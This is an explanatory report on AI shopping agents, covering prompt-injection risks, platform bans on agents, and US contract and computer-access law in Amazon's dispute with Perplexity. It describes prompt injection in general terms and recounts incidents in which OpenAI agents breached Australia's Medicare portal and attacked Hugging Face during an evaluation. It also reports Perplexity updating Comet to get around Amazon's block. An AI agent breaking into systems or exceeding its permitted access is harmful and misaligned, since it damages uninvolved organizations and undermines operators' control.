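An agent that buys for a customer usually needs access to the customer's account. The main danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. According to PPC Land, researchers at Brave Software and LayerX found several serious flaws in the Comet browser between August and October 2025, some of which could let attackers steal login details. The researchers demonstrated these flaws but did not report any thefts from Amazon customers.

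Perplexity says that Comet stores login details only on the user's device. This should limit the damage if someone broke into the company's servers. It offers less protection against prompt injection, because the agent is already working on the user's device, often logged in to the user's account.

Amazon has raised a similar concern about Muse, the Meta assistant it blocked in September 2026. Amazon says Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse and accuses Perplexity of misleading a court*). When Meta launched Muse, it said the assistant "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". Meta says these go into secure storage, and the agent can use them without seeing them.

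Both companies could be right, since a system can store a password without showing it to the language model. That would make it harder to trick the model into revealing the password, but it wouldn't necessarily stop an attacker from tricking the agent into placing an order. Customers would still have to trust Meta to store their passwords safely.

Simulated shoppers don't need any real customer's password. A study can avoid this risk by using test accounts with no personal payment details.

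### When OpenAI's agents harmed outside organizations

The most serious harm from agents in 2026 happened outside shopping. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI didn't tell the government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

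In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation of their cybersecurity skills. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarizes an independent investigation, which estimated that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages and files and about 700 took part in the attack. In October, Willison (2026) noted signs of "rogue" OpenAI agents on Wikimedia projects as well. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

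The Hugging Face attack shows that agents in a test can affect organizations that never agreed to take part, even when the operators intend to keep the agents isolated. A team that deliberately sends agents to a live shop starts without that isolation. But neither Medicare's portal nor Hugging Face was a shop, and the agents weren't simulating customers, so we can't use these incidents to estimate how likely a shopping study is to go badly wrong.

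Outsiders may also struggle to find out what happened in an incident. In the Hugging Face case, investigators reached some of their main findings only after OpenAI gave them more complete data. A small shop would be even less able to reconstruct an incident from its own records, so it would depend on the agents' operators to keep full logs and report problems quickly.

### Identity checks and the people agents help

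Shops may respond to agents with checks that make shopping harder for everyone. Google advises advertisers to protect their sites' forms with reCAPTCHA, its tool for telling people from bots, and to consider asking visitors to confirm their email address. Each extra step takes time, and some customers will give up.

Suppose a shop gets 49,000 sessions from people and 1,000 from agents, as in the earlier example, and adds a ten-second check to every session. People would spend about 136 hours in total on the check. If 1% of them left because of it, and would otherwise have bought at the usual 3% rate, the shop would also lose about 15 sales. That loss could easily be bigger than the one the agents would have caused.

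Showing the check only in suspicious sessions would take much less of people's time. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of people, 490 would see the check and spend a total of about 80 minutes on it. MediaPost's *IAB Opens AI Bot Guidance For New Web Rules* quotes Dave Bellous, an industry executive, who similarly argues for graduated controls and says that "blanket bot-blocking is no longer a useful strategy".

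Delegated agents can also make shops easier to use. A person who can't see the screen or has trouble using a mouse could ask an agent to compare products and fill in the delivery form. Many agents already read the accessibility tree that screen readers use. The labels that *Machine-Readable Ads* recommends for agents include text descriptions of images, which also help blind people if they are accurate.

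EMARKETER suggests that smaller shops may welcome agents that bring sales, even if the agents also push prices down. Simulated shoppers bring no sales, and customers gain from them only if the results lead to improvements in the shop.

A shop that tries to block every agent could shut out some of the customers who need help most. Picture puzzles are already a barrier for blind people, and the shop might also block an agent that a blind customer sends instead.

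## What platforms' terms of service forbid and whom they bind

Besides blocking agents, a shop can forbid them in its terms of service, the contract it offers to visitors or account holders. Amazon calls these terms its conditions of use, and eBay calls them its user agreement. A written ban is easy to add, but it binds visitors as a contract only if they agreed to it, and an agent can finish a whole session without its operator looking at the site.

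### Five large shops' rules

| Shop | Version | Rule for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 30 May 2025, agent rules unchanged in the update of 14 August 2026 | Must identify themselves, and must stay away if Amazon asks |
| eBay | In force since 20 February 2026 | No automated access without eBay's permission |
| Shopify | 2 March 2026 | Need written authorization and must identify themselves |
| Walmart | Wording before the update of 9 September 2026 | No automated access |
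| Target | 22 March 2026 | May shop if the customer authorizes them, and the customer answers for mistakes |

Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) define an agent as software that acts autonomously or semi-autonomously for any person or organization. An agent must identify itself in the user agent string of every request as "Agent/[agent name]". It may not imitate the speed or pattern of human typing, solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep computers out, or answer untruthfully when asked whether it is human. These rules conflict with the purpose of simulated shoppers, which is to behave like people.

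An older clause in the same document is stricter. Amazon's license to use the site excludes robots and similar data-gathering tools, as well as any collection and use of product listings, descriptions or prices. Together, the two clauses seem to allow an agent that identifies itself and buys something, but not one that records what it sees. The license also covers only personal and non-commercial use, which rules out most companies' tests.

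Amazon changed other parts of the document in August 2026 but kept the agent rules, according to PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* (2026). A separate agreement has placed similar duties on sellers and their software suppliers since 4 March 2026.

eBay's ban covers more than its best-known phrase suggests. Morton (2026), in *eBay Explicitly Bans AI "Buy For Me" Agents*, compared the old and new wording. The old version already prohibited automated access for any purpose without permission. The new one adds examples, including "LLM-driven bots" and any process that tries to place orders "without human review". An agent whose user approves each order might seem to escape, but it would still be an LLM-driven bot. eBay's summary of its next update, in force since 28 June 2026, doesn't mention agents, according to Value Added Resource's *eBay User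 Agreement Update June 2026* (2026).

Shopify's rules are harder to work out because they appear in several places. Shopify's consumer terms (2026) cover its Shop app, its Shop Pay checkout and its features on merchants' own sites. They require agents to have written authorization and to follow the same naming format as in Amazon's terms. Even an authorized agent may not gather data to train AI. Another clause prohibits access by "automated or manual means" without permission. Taken literally, this would stop people from using the service by hand, which Shopify presumably didn't intend.

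A research team could breach Shopify's terms if its agents used Shop Pay, even with the shop owner's full consent.

Shopify's robots.txt file, which gives instructions to automated visitors, is less strict. Modern Retail's *Shopify quietly sets boundaries for AI agents on merchant sites* (2025) quotes a line in the file against "buy-for-me" agents, scraping and any process that completes payment "without a final review step". An agent that filled a cart and left the payment to its user would probably comply with the file, but not with the consumer terms. Shopify also has an official route for developers, in which agents identify themselves to Shopify, receive a level of access and can build carts.

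Walmart's earlier terms barred any "robot, spider, or other automatic device" from its site for any purpose, according to ConductAtlas' *Walmart Terms of Use*. Walmart changed its restrictions on AI and scraping, effective 9 September 2026.

Target, by contrast, lets customers authorize an approved agent to sign in, fill carts, and place and return orders, according to EMARKETER's *Target limits liability as AI shopping assistants gain traction*. It set these terms as it prepared to let customers shop through Google's Gemini. The terms, as quoted by TechSpot, treat the agent's purchases as "transactions authorized by you". Target tells customers to review their orders and doesn't promise that an agent will act as they intend.

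The clauses at Amazon, eBay and Shopify make no exception for research. A university team needs permission just as a company does.

### When terms bind a visitor

US courts ask whether a visitor had notice of the terms and agreed to them. Making people tick a box or click "I agree", which lawyers call clickwrap, usually creates a binding contract. Terms are much harder to enforce under browsewrap, where the site only links to them, often at the foot of the page, and declares that anyone who uses the site accepts them.

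In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), people had downloaded free software from a page that mentioned the license terms only if they scrolled past the download button. A federal appeals court held that clicking "Download" did not show agreement to terms a reasonable person wouldn't have noticed.

Kevin Nguyen ordered two cheap tablets from Barnes & Noble, which canceled the order. The bookseller's website linked to its terms on every page, close to the buttons he clicked at checkout. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that these links did not bind him to the terms without some notice that clicking meant agreeing.

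The same court set out a two-part test in *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022). The site must give reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms, and the visitor must then do something that clearly shows agreement, such as clicking a button. The notice in that case failed the test because it was in tiny gray type.

A visitor who knows the terms is more likely to be bound by them. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), Verio used a robot to query Register.com's database of website owners every day. The terms appeared only after each query, so Verio could not have seen them before its first. But Verio kept returning and admitted that it knew the terms, and the court held it to them. An agent study resembles this case more closely than *Nguyen*, because it also involves an organization that repeatedly sends a program to a site.

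Amazon and Shopify both state that using their services means agreeing to their terms. After these rulings, that statement alone wouldn't bind every visitor. Lawyers for retailers seem to recognize this. In *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*, Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) advise shops to adopt both explicit bans on agents and "conspicuous consent mechanisms".

It's less clear how the test for notice applies when an agent does the browsing. Type size and color matter to a person looking at a screen, but an agent that reads the page's code may receive the link to the terms however small it is. The agents in Lu and colleagues' study, however, received mainly product details and filters. A court would probably care more about what the operator knew than about what the model received.

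### Meta v. Bright Data

Even terms that bind a company may not cover everything it does. Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells web data and the tools to collect it, had accounts on Facebook and Instagram and also collected public information from them. Meta, which owns both sites, sued Bright Data for breach of contract in 2023.

Judge Edward Chen of the federal district court in northern California ruled for Bright Data against Meta in January 2024. He read Meta's terms as governing the "use" of Facebook and Instagram by people with accounts, and held that they didn't prohibit collecting public data while logged out. Meta had no adequate evidence that Bright Data had collected data that required a login. Bright Data's tools could get past CAPTCHAs, but that didn't prove they had reached private pages.

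Meta also argued that its terms still bound Bright Data after the company closed its accounts. Chen rejected this because it would have let Meta permanently prohibit a former user from collecting public data. Meta dropped the rest of the case the following month.

The ruling interprets one company's contract, so it doesn't establish a general right to collect data while logged out. Amazon's conditions apply when people "visit or shop at Amazon.com", wording that covers visitors without accounts more clearly than Meta's did. A platform can also rewrite its terms after losing a case like this.

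Federal copyright law may also limit such contracts. In May 2024, Judge William Alsup of the same court dismissed similar claims by the social network X against Bright Data, partly because copyright law overrode X's attempt to control the copying of public posts. That reasoning would help a researcher who copied product listings more than one whose agents filled carts.

### Who agrees when an agent clicks

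An LLM agent isn't a legal person and can't be a party to a contract. If it clicks "I agree", the question is who has agreed to the terms.

US laws on contracts made by software predate language models that can shop. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that can start an action or respond to a message without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what they were doing or read the terms. A program can also form a contract with a person. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, an electronic agent's involvement likewise doesn't invalidate a contract, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

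The official comments on the 1999 law describe an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it. They also allow for programs that learn and act autonomously, and leave courts free to interpret the definition with such programs in mind. So an operator can't avoid a contract just because no human read it.

Attribution is harder when an agent does something its user didn't ask for. If a user tells an agent to compare prices and it also opens an account, the user could argue that this went beyond the instructions. The shop could reply that the user chose the agent and set it running. Under the statutes, a program's action can bind someone, but the statutes don't specify how far a language model's unexpected action can be attributed to its user.

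In a university study, it may also be unclear who accepted the platform's terms. A graduate student who runs the agent may have no authority to sign contracts for the university, so the student could be the one who agreed to them. It makes sense to settle this before the first session.

### Three kinds of visit

If a researcher's simulated shoppers browse Amazon while logged out, a link to the terms at the foot of the page probably wouldn't bind the researcher under *Nguyen*, provided the researcher had never noticed it. But a researcher who plans a study carefully is likely to read the terms, and *Register.com* is then the closer precedent. Careless researchers therefore have a better contract defense than careful ones, though it is harder for them to claim ignorance once the site has sent a warning.

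Creating accounts for invented personas makes the researcher's contract problem worse. Opening an account usually involves a click beside a notice of the terms. An invented persona can't be a party to a contract, so the researcher or university agrees to the terms, once for each account. Shopify's terms also require truthful information at registration, and an agent playing an invented freelance designer from Austin can't supply a truthful name and contact details for him.

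LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ Labs shows the risk. hiQ sold employers analyses based on public LinkedIn profiles, and it hired contractors who used false identities on the site to check its data. In November 2022, Judge Chen found that these false accounts breached LinkedIn's user agreement. He found that hiQ's scraping breached it too, but left open whether LinkedIn had waited too long to object, so hiQ had a stronger defense for the scraping than for the accounts.

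A customer who delegates a purchase to an agent has normally already agreed to the platform's terms through an ordinary account. Amazon holds account holders responsible for everything that happens under their account or password. It also applies its agent rules to anyone who uses or allows an agent, so a customer whose agent doesn't identify itself may be in breach even though the sale is genuine. Shopify's terms forbid sharing a password or giving others access to an account without permission.

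The customer will usually pay for the agent's mistakes as well, unless the shop accepts a return. The 1999 law lets people cancel a transaction if they made an error while dealing with a shop's automated system and had no chance to prevent or correct it. They must report the error promptly and must not have benefited from the purchase. It's uncertain whether an agent's wrong order counts as its user's error. Even if it does, most checkouts show the order before payment, which gives the buyer or the agent a chance to correct it.

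### What a platform can do about a breach

A platform's quickest remedy is to block the agent, which doesn't require a court. Amazon reserves the right to limit any agent's access by technical means. It can also cancel orders and close accounts at its discretion, and Shopify can close accounts in the same way. For a regular customer, losing an account could be far worse than losing the use of an agent. A research team might lose only its test accounts, unless the platform linked them to the researchers' own accounts.

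Damages are harder to win because they normally compensate for a loss that the breach caused, and the claimant must prove that loss with reasonable certainty. The agents in Lu and colleagues' study took about 6,300 actions. If an outside team did the same without permission and each action cost Amazon a tenth of a cent in computing, the total would be about $6. Staff time spent finding the agents and cleaning the records would cost far more, but Amazon would have to separate that time from its daily work against other bots.

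Much of the loss may also fall on sellers rather than the platform. In the earlier example of a $20 advertising budget, the seller lost up to $22.50 in profit, while the platform lost little or nothing. Sellers aren't parties to the contract between Amazon and its visitors, so they may have no claim under it. Shopify's terms partly address this by requiring users to cover Shopify's costs, including reasonable attorneys' fees, if their breach leads to a claim, expressly including claims by merchants.

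Some platforms' terms set in advance what a user owes for a breach. In 2024, X added a charge of $15,000 for every million posts that someone views or requests in a day while violating its terms. Courts can refuse to enforce such a charge if it looks like a penalty rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss. Amazon's conditions and Shopify's consumer terms contain no comparable charge for agents.

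A platform that can't show much financial loss may prefer an injunction, a court order to stop. Southwest Airlines obtained a preliminary injunction in 2021 against Kiwi.com, an online travel agency that kept selling Southwest's flights after Southwest sent it letters citing the airline's terms. LinkedIn's case against hiQ ended in December 2022 with a permanent injunction against hiQ and a judgment for $500,000. Both sides agreed to that figure, so it doesn't show what LinkedIn could have proved at trial.

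Amazon's update of 14 August 2026 makes public rulings about its own customers less likely. Almost all disputes over the use of its services must now go to individual arbitration, a private alternative to court, after a 60-day attempt to settle. Customers can opt out only by no longer using Amazon. Amazon may still ask a court to stop misuse of its intellectual property. PPC Land notes that an arbitrator's decision about one customer's agent would set no precedent for other customers.

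### How Amazon blocked Muse

Amazon's dispute with Meta over the Muse assistant began when Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon.com from the assistant entirely, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Meta declined, and Amazon told Bloomberg that it began blocking Muse on the evening of Sunday, 20 September 2026.

People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a pop-up. According to Constantin, it read, "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use," with a note that customers had agreed to those conditions.

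The notice's wording matters legally because Amazon's contract is with the customer. The notice therefore has effect even if Meta never agreed to anything. It also removes any doubt about whether the customer knows the rule, so someone who tries again after reading it is in much the same position as Verio. Amazon's conditions separately forbid access by any agent that Amazon has asked to stay away.

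Besides its concern about stored login details, Amazon objected that Meta had never told it Muse would use the store, and that the agent didn't identify itself while browsing. It also accused Muse of scraping account data and of bypassing the personalized parts of the store's pages, so that customers saw products unrelated to their shopping history. Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part.

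Meta's assurances about passwords don't address the complaint about identification. The company didn't respond when Bloomberg, Business Insider and Bishop asked about the block. Meta refused Amazon's request, so it evidently thinks Muse is allowed to shop there, but unlike Perplexity, it hasn't set out a legal argument.

Four days after the block began, TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. That would expand a dispute with two companies into a policy against most of the leading shopping agents.

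The timing may be partly due to a court ruling. In August, the Ninth Circuit ruled against Amazon's use of hacking laws to keep out Perplexity's Comet browser, but Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, notes that Amazon can still set rules through its terms. The Muse notice relied on those terms.

### Protection for customers or a barrier to rivals

Amazon presents its rules as protection for shoppers. An agent with access to an account can leak personal data or buy the wrong thing, and Amazon may have to deal with the complaint even if another company built the agent. When Amazon objected to Perplexity's Comet in 2025, it also argued that agents would make shopping on its site worse. Perplexity called Amazon's demand "bullying", according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025). Perplexity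 mainly argues that an agent inherits the permissions of the user who sent it.

The rules also protect Amazon's advertising revenue because, as PPC Land notes, an agent may buy a product without loading any sponsored listings. Amazon sells its own AI shopping tools as well. Juozas Kaziukėnas, an independent analyst quoted by Digiday, said that if AI shopping is the future, "Amazon wants to build it itself".

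One of those tools, Amazon's "Buy For Me" test, seems inconsistent with the company's argument about consent. It uses an AI agent to offer products from other companies' websites in Amazon's app. According to Morton, some small businesses complained that Amazon had used their product data without asking. If Amazon thinks restaurants should decide whether a delivery app may list them, the same principle should apply to small shops.

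eBay's rules raise a similar question because some agents can get permission. MediaPost's *eBay Blocks 3rd-Party Agents, Eyes New Attribution Models* describes a closed system that shuts out bots from Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Perplexity but lets in OpenAI's, whose Operator agent had eBay as a launch partner. Approval gives eBay a chance to check an agent's security. It also lets eBay choose which AI companies its customers can use.

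In *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, Marro and Torr (2026) make the broader economic case against such bans. A platform becomes more useful as more people join it, and it can keep them by making it hard to move their data or use a rival alongside it. Connecting two services used to require custom software and the platform's cooperation. An agent can use the pages made for people, so it can compare offers across shops even if the shops object. This should make switching easier and force shops to compete harder.

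Marro and Torr accept that agents also bring security risks, legal friction and possible dependence on the companies that make them. A customer who buys everything through Muse is no longer tied to Amazon but is similarly tied to Meta. They acknowledge that economists disagree about whether lower switching costs always increase competition.

A commercial motive doesn't by itself make a ban unlawful, because US antitrust law seldom forces a company to deal with its rivals, as the Supreme Court stressed in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). The security concerns also have a real basis despite that motive, since researchers found flaws in Comet.

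The rules are easier to judge than the motives behind them. Requiring agents to identify themselves takes an honest developer almost no effort and would solve many of the problems with statistics and advertising. An unlimited right to refuse agents is harder to defend as customer protection, because a platform could shut out an agent that meets every security requirement. Amazon's conditions include both. If safety were the main concern, Amazon could publish its requirements and admit any agent that met them.

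The competition argument hardly applies to simulated shoppers, because they have no customer whose choice a ban could restrict. Researchers object instead that these terms require an outside team to ask a marketplace for permission before testing it with automated visitors. A team may need to send many such visitors to check whether the marketplace favors its own products in search results.

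## Computer-access and property law

A shop that can't show that a visitor agreed to its terms may still be able to sue under laws that apply to everyone. In the United States, the main one is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal law against unauthorized computer access. It is a criminal law, but companies can also sue under it. Trespass to chattels, a much older claim, covers interference with physical property such as servers.

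Congress wrote the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) with hackers in mind. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital-rights group filed with Mozilla and three other organizations in Amazon's case against Perplexity, says the film *WarGames* alarmed lawmakers in the 1980s. In it, a teenager breaks into a military supercomputer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Courts have since had to decide whether the law also covers people who simply use a website in a way its owner dislikes.

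### What a company has to prove

Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists five things that a company must show to win a civil claim. The defendant must have:

1. intentionally accessed a computer
2. without authorization, or beyond the access it was allowed
3. and thereby obtained information
4. from a protected computer
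5. causing a total loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

Two of these elements are easy to show against an agent's operator, because in practice any computer connected to the internet is a protected computer, and reading a page usually counts as obtaining information. Most disputes are about access, authorization and loss.

The CFAA's definition of loss includes the cost of responding to an intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring data. It includes lost revenue only if the intrusion interrupted the service. Wasted advertising money, or a sale missed because an agent held the last pair of shoes, would therefore probably not count. Staff time can count, and 50 hours at $100 an hour would reach the $5,000 threshold.

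The CFAA's $5,000 loss threshold stops some claims. In 2024, a Delaware jury found that Booking.com had violated the CFAA in a dispute over Ryanair's website, but the judge overturned the verdict in January 2025 because Ryanair had not proved enough qualifying losses.

### When access is unauthorized

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a license plate in a police database that he was allowed to use for his job. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access. A person exceeds authorized access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as restricted files or folders, not by looking at permitted information for a bad reason. The Court compared this to a gate that is either up or down. It did not decide whether the gate must be a technical barrier, such as a password, or can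 also be a written rule.

The Ninth Circuit had already considered a case in which users allowed a company to access their accounts but the website prohibited it. Power Ventures ran a site that brought together people's accounts on different social networks. With its users' permission, it used their Facebook accounts to send promotional messages. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP address, and Power switched to other addresses.

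In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the court held that users' permission was no longer enough to authorize Power's access once Facebook had sent it a cease-and-desist letter. The court compared this to a bank, which can refuse entry to someone carrying a shotgun even if a friend has given that person permission to fetch jewelry from a safe deposit box. But the court said that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

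LinkedIn sent a similar letter to hiQ, which was copying public profiles, but the same court took hiQ's side on the CFAA in 2022. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) summarizes *hiQ v. LinkedIn* as holding that scraping public data is not access "without authorization". The ruling was slightly more tentative, because it concerned a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while a case continues. The judges found that hiQ had raised serious questions about whether the CFAA applied to pages that anyone could open, which have no gate in *Van Buren*'s sense.

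### Amazon sues Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity at first resembled *Power Ventures*. Customers let the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser shop in their Amazon accounts, and Amazon objected. According to Ropes & Gray, Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to give the assistant a user agent string that would have let Amazon recognize and block it.

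On 19 August 2025, Amazon set up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts. According to the complaint, as quoted by PPC Land, Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to get around it. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September, and on 31 October its lawyers sent a formal demand to stop.

Amazon sued Perplexity four days later, in November 2025. According to MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025), Amazon argued that a trespass is no less unlawful when it "involves code rather than a lockpick". Amazon also sued under California's computer-crime law, which resembles the CFAA but defines access more broadly.

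Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in northern California granted a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026, relying on *Power Ventures*. She found "strong evidence" that Comet had entered customers' password-protected accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. Amazon also showed that it had spent well over $5,000 on its response, including employees' time building tools to block Comet. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that Chesney also ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained.

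The Ninth Circuit paused the order on 17 March, the day it was due to take effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026). Customers could therefore keep using Comet on Amazon during the appeal.

### Who was using the account?

The appeal depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the customer's computer and requests pages from Amazon. When the customer asks the assistant to find something, Comet takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to go next.

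Perplexity argued that its computers had never accessed Amazon's. It compared its assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon's expert had conceded that Perplexity's computers made no direct requests to Amazon.com, according to PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*.

Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers were not passive, because they sent the assistant instructions for navigating the store. Rijo reports that Amazon also cited Perplexity's own description of the assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. This is a fair objection to the Safari comparison, because Comet's assistant may decide which of twenty speakers to open, whereas autofill enters an address the customer has already saved.

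EFF and its partners filed a brief supporting Perplexity. They point out that most of Amazon's pages are public and that Amazon, in its privacy notice, suggests signing out to browse more privately. This argument doesn't cover checkout or past orders. They acknowledge that Comet's assistant can see private information if the customer opens a page that displays it or tells the assistant to open one.

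The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University were more concerned about research. *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) argues that journalists and academics need automated tools to study large platforms, and that these tools often resemble Perplexity's. If Perplexity were liable, journalists and academics could face civil and criminal penalties for similar work. Amazon had not sued any researchers, but a ruling on the meaning of "access" would have applied to them too.

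At the hearing in Seattle on 11 June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the customer might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to a Reuters report on Stockopedia. Another judge on the panel, John Hinderaker, asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

### The Ninth Circuit's answer

On 4 August 2026, the three judges canceled the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to win its claims under the computer-crime laws. Judge Milan Smith wrote the opinion. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the reasoning, which has three main steps:

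- Access means gaining entry to a computer system, and Perplexity's servers did not communicate with Amazon's. Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions was not entry.
- The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains unauthorized access, which means a person or an organization. The assistant is a tool, so it can't be the one that accesses Amazon.
- The customer therefore accesses Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help.

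The judges distinguished *Power Ventures* because Power had directly caused messages to be sent on Facebook, and because the court in that case had assumed, without much analysis, that Power had accessed Facebook's servers. They found a closer match in *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), where a lower court declined to apply the CFAA to a browser extension that collected data already on the user's computer. Comet's assistant did more than that extension, but neither company's servers contacted the website directly.

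The judges also applied the rule of lenity, which tells courts to read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favor. If Perplexity had broken the law by entering Amazon's computers, its customers might have committed a crime by helping. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one. The state law defines access more broadly, but Amazon still had to show that Perplexity itself accessed its computers or caused the access.

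Amazon also failed to show that it needed an injunction. The judges found its evidence of irreparable harm weak and abstract and its security concerns unconvincing, according to Cooley. They said an injunction "would impair consumer choice", MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reported.

The decision protects customers from a harsh law, but it gives great weight to which computer sends the request. A customer who types "find a cheap speaker" sets the goal, but Perplexity's servers determine most of the clicks. If Perplexity ran the same browser in its own data center, the customer's experience might be almost identical, but Perplexity's servers would contact Amazon directly. WSGR Data Advisor therefore advises developers to avoid such direct connections. Following this advice could make agents harder for shops to recognize, because an agent on a customer's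 computer shares the customer's network address.

Law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, points to Ticketmaster's 2007 win against RMG, which supplied ticket brokers with software for buying scarce tickets. The facts are unclear, but as Goldman reads them, the brokers ran the software while RMG relayed their requests through its own network addresses to avoid blocks. He suggests that courts may have to examine how much a software company does for its users, which would make these cases expensive and their results hard to predict.

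### What Amazon can still argue

The judges said they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that they did not decide whether Perplexity lacked authorization or whether Amazon had proved enough loss. They also left open whether a developer with more control over its agent could be the one accessing a site. Amazon can still enforce its terms of service and bring other claims, such as trespass to chattels.

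Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit on 18 August to reconsider the ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

On 21 September, around the time it blocked Meta's Muse, Amazon returned to the district court with an amended complaint that relied more on contract law. It also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. According to Constantin, Amazon alleges that Perplexity told the judges something its own servers showed to be untrue. If this concerns direct contact between the two companies' servers, it could undermine the main factual basis for the August ruling, and it would also conflict with what Amazon's own expert had conceded.

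### When no customer is involved

The August ruling probably helps companies that make shopping agents more than it helps researchers who run simulated shoppers. Perplexity won because the customer, rather than the company, was using the account, and a simulated shopper has no such customer. The research team writes the instructions, starts the browser and usually runs it on computers it controls, so a court that followed the same reasoning would probably find that the team accessed the shop. The judges did not consider simulated shoppers, so this is an inference.

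The CFAA's "whoever" includes organizations, so a shop might also sue the researchers' university or employer. The company that supplies the language model would have a stronger defense because, like Perplexity, it receives a description of the page and sends back the next action but normally doesn't contact the shop.

The party that accesses a site can be liable only if the access is unauthorized. The table shows the most likely legal position in the western states, where the Ninth Circuit's decisions are binding.

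| What the simulated shopper does | CFAA risk to the researcher | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Browses public pages while logged out | Low | *hiQ* suggests that public pages need no authorization |
| Keeps browsing public pages after a letter from the shop | Fairly low | hiQ had also received a letter |
| Uses an account opened for an invented persona | Uncertain | The shop issued the login, but on the basis of false information |
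| Uses an account after the shop has told the team to stop | High | *Power Ventures* |

A shopping cart is harder to classify as public or restricted. Many shops let visitors fill one without logging in, which suggests it is as public as a product page. But *hiQ* was about reading and copying information, and a court might distinguish that from an action that reserves stock.

The remaining question is loss, which would be mainly staff time, as in a contract claim. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court said that the federal law's definitions of damage and loss focus on technological harms, such as corrupted files. A researcher could therefore argue that hours spent studying harmless traffic shouldn't count. But Chesney accepted as loss the money Amazon spent on tools to block Comet, and the appeals court did not reject that finding. California's law doesn't have the federal law's $5,000 minimum,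 so a smaller loss could support a claim there.

### Research with false accounts

The best-known ruling on researchers who break a site's terms is *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020). Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to test whether hiring websites' algorithms discriminated by race or gender. They planned to create profiles for invented employers and job seekers, which the sites' terms prohibited. They feared prosecution under the CFAA and challenged the law in court with the ACLU's help.

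Judge John Bates of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., ruled that breaking a website's terms in this way was not a crime under the CFAA. He then dismissed the case because the researchers no longer had reason to fear prosecution. *Van Buren* supported a similarly narrow reading the following year.

*Sandvig* is useful to anyone planning a study because its invented job seekers are a lot like invented shoppers. But a district court's decision doesn't bind other courts, and this one did not protect the researchers from a claim for breach of contract. The case is also limited because no site had individually told the researchers to stop.

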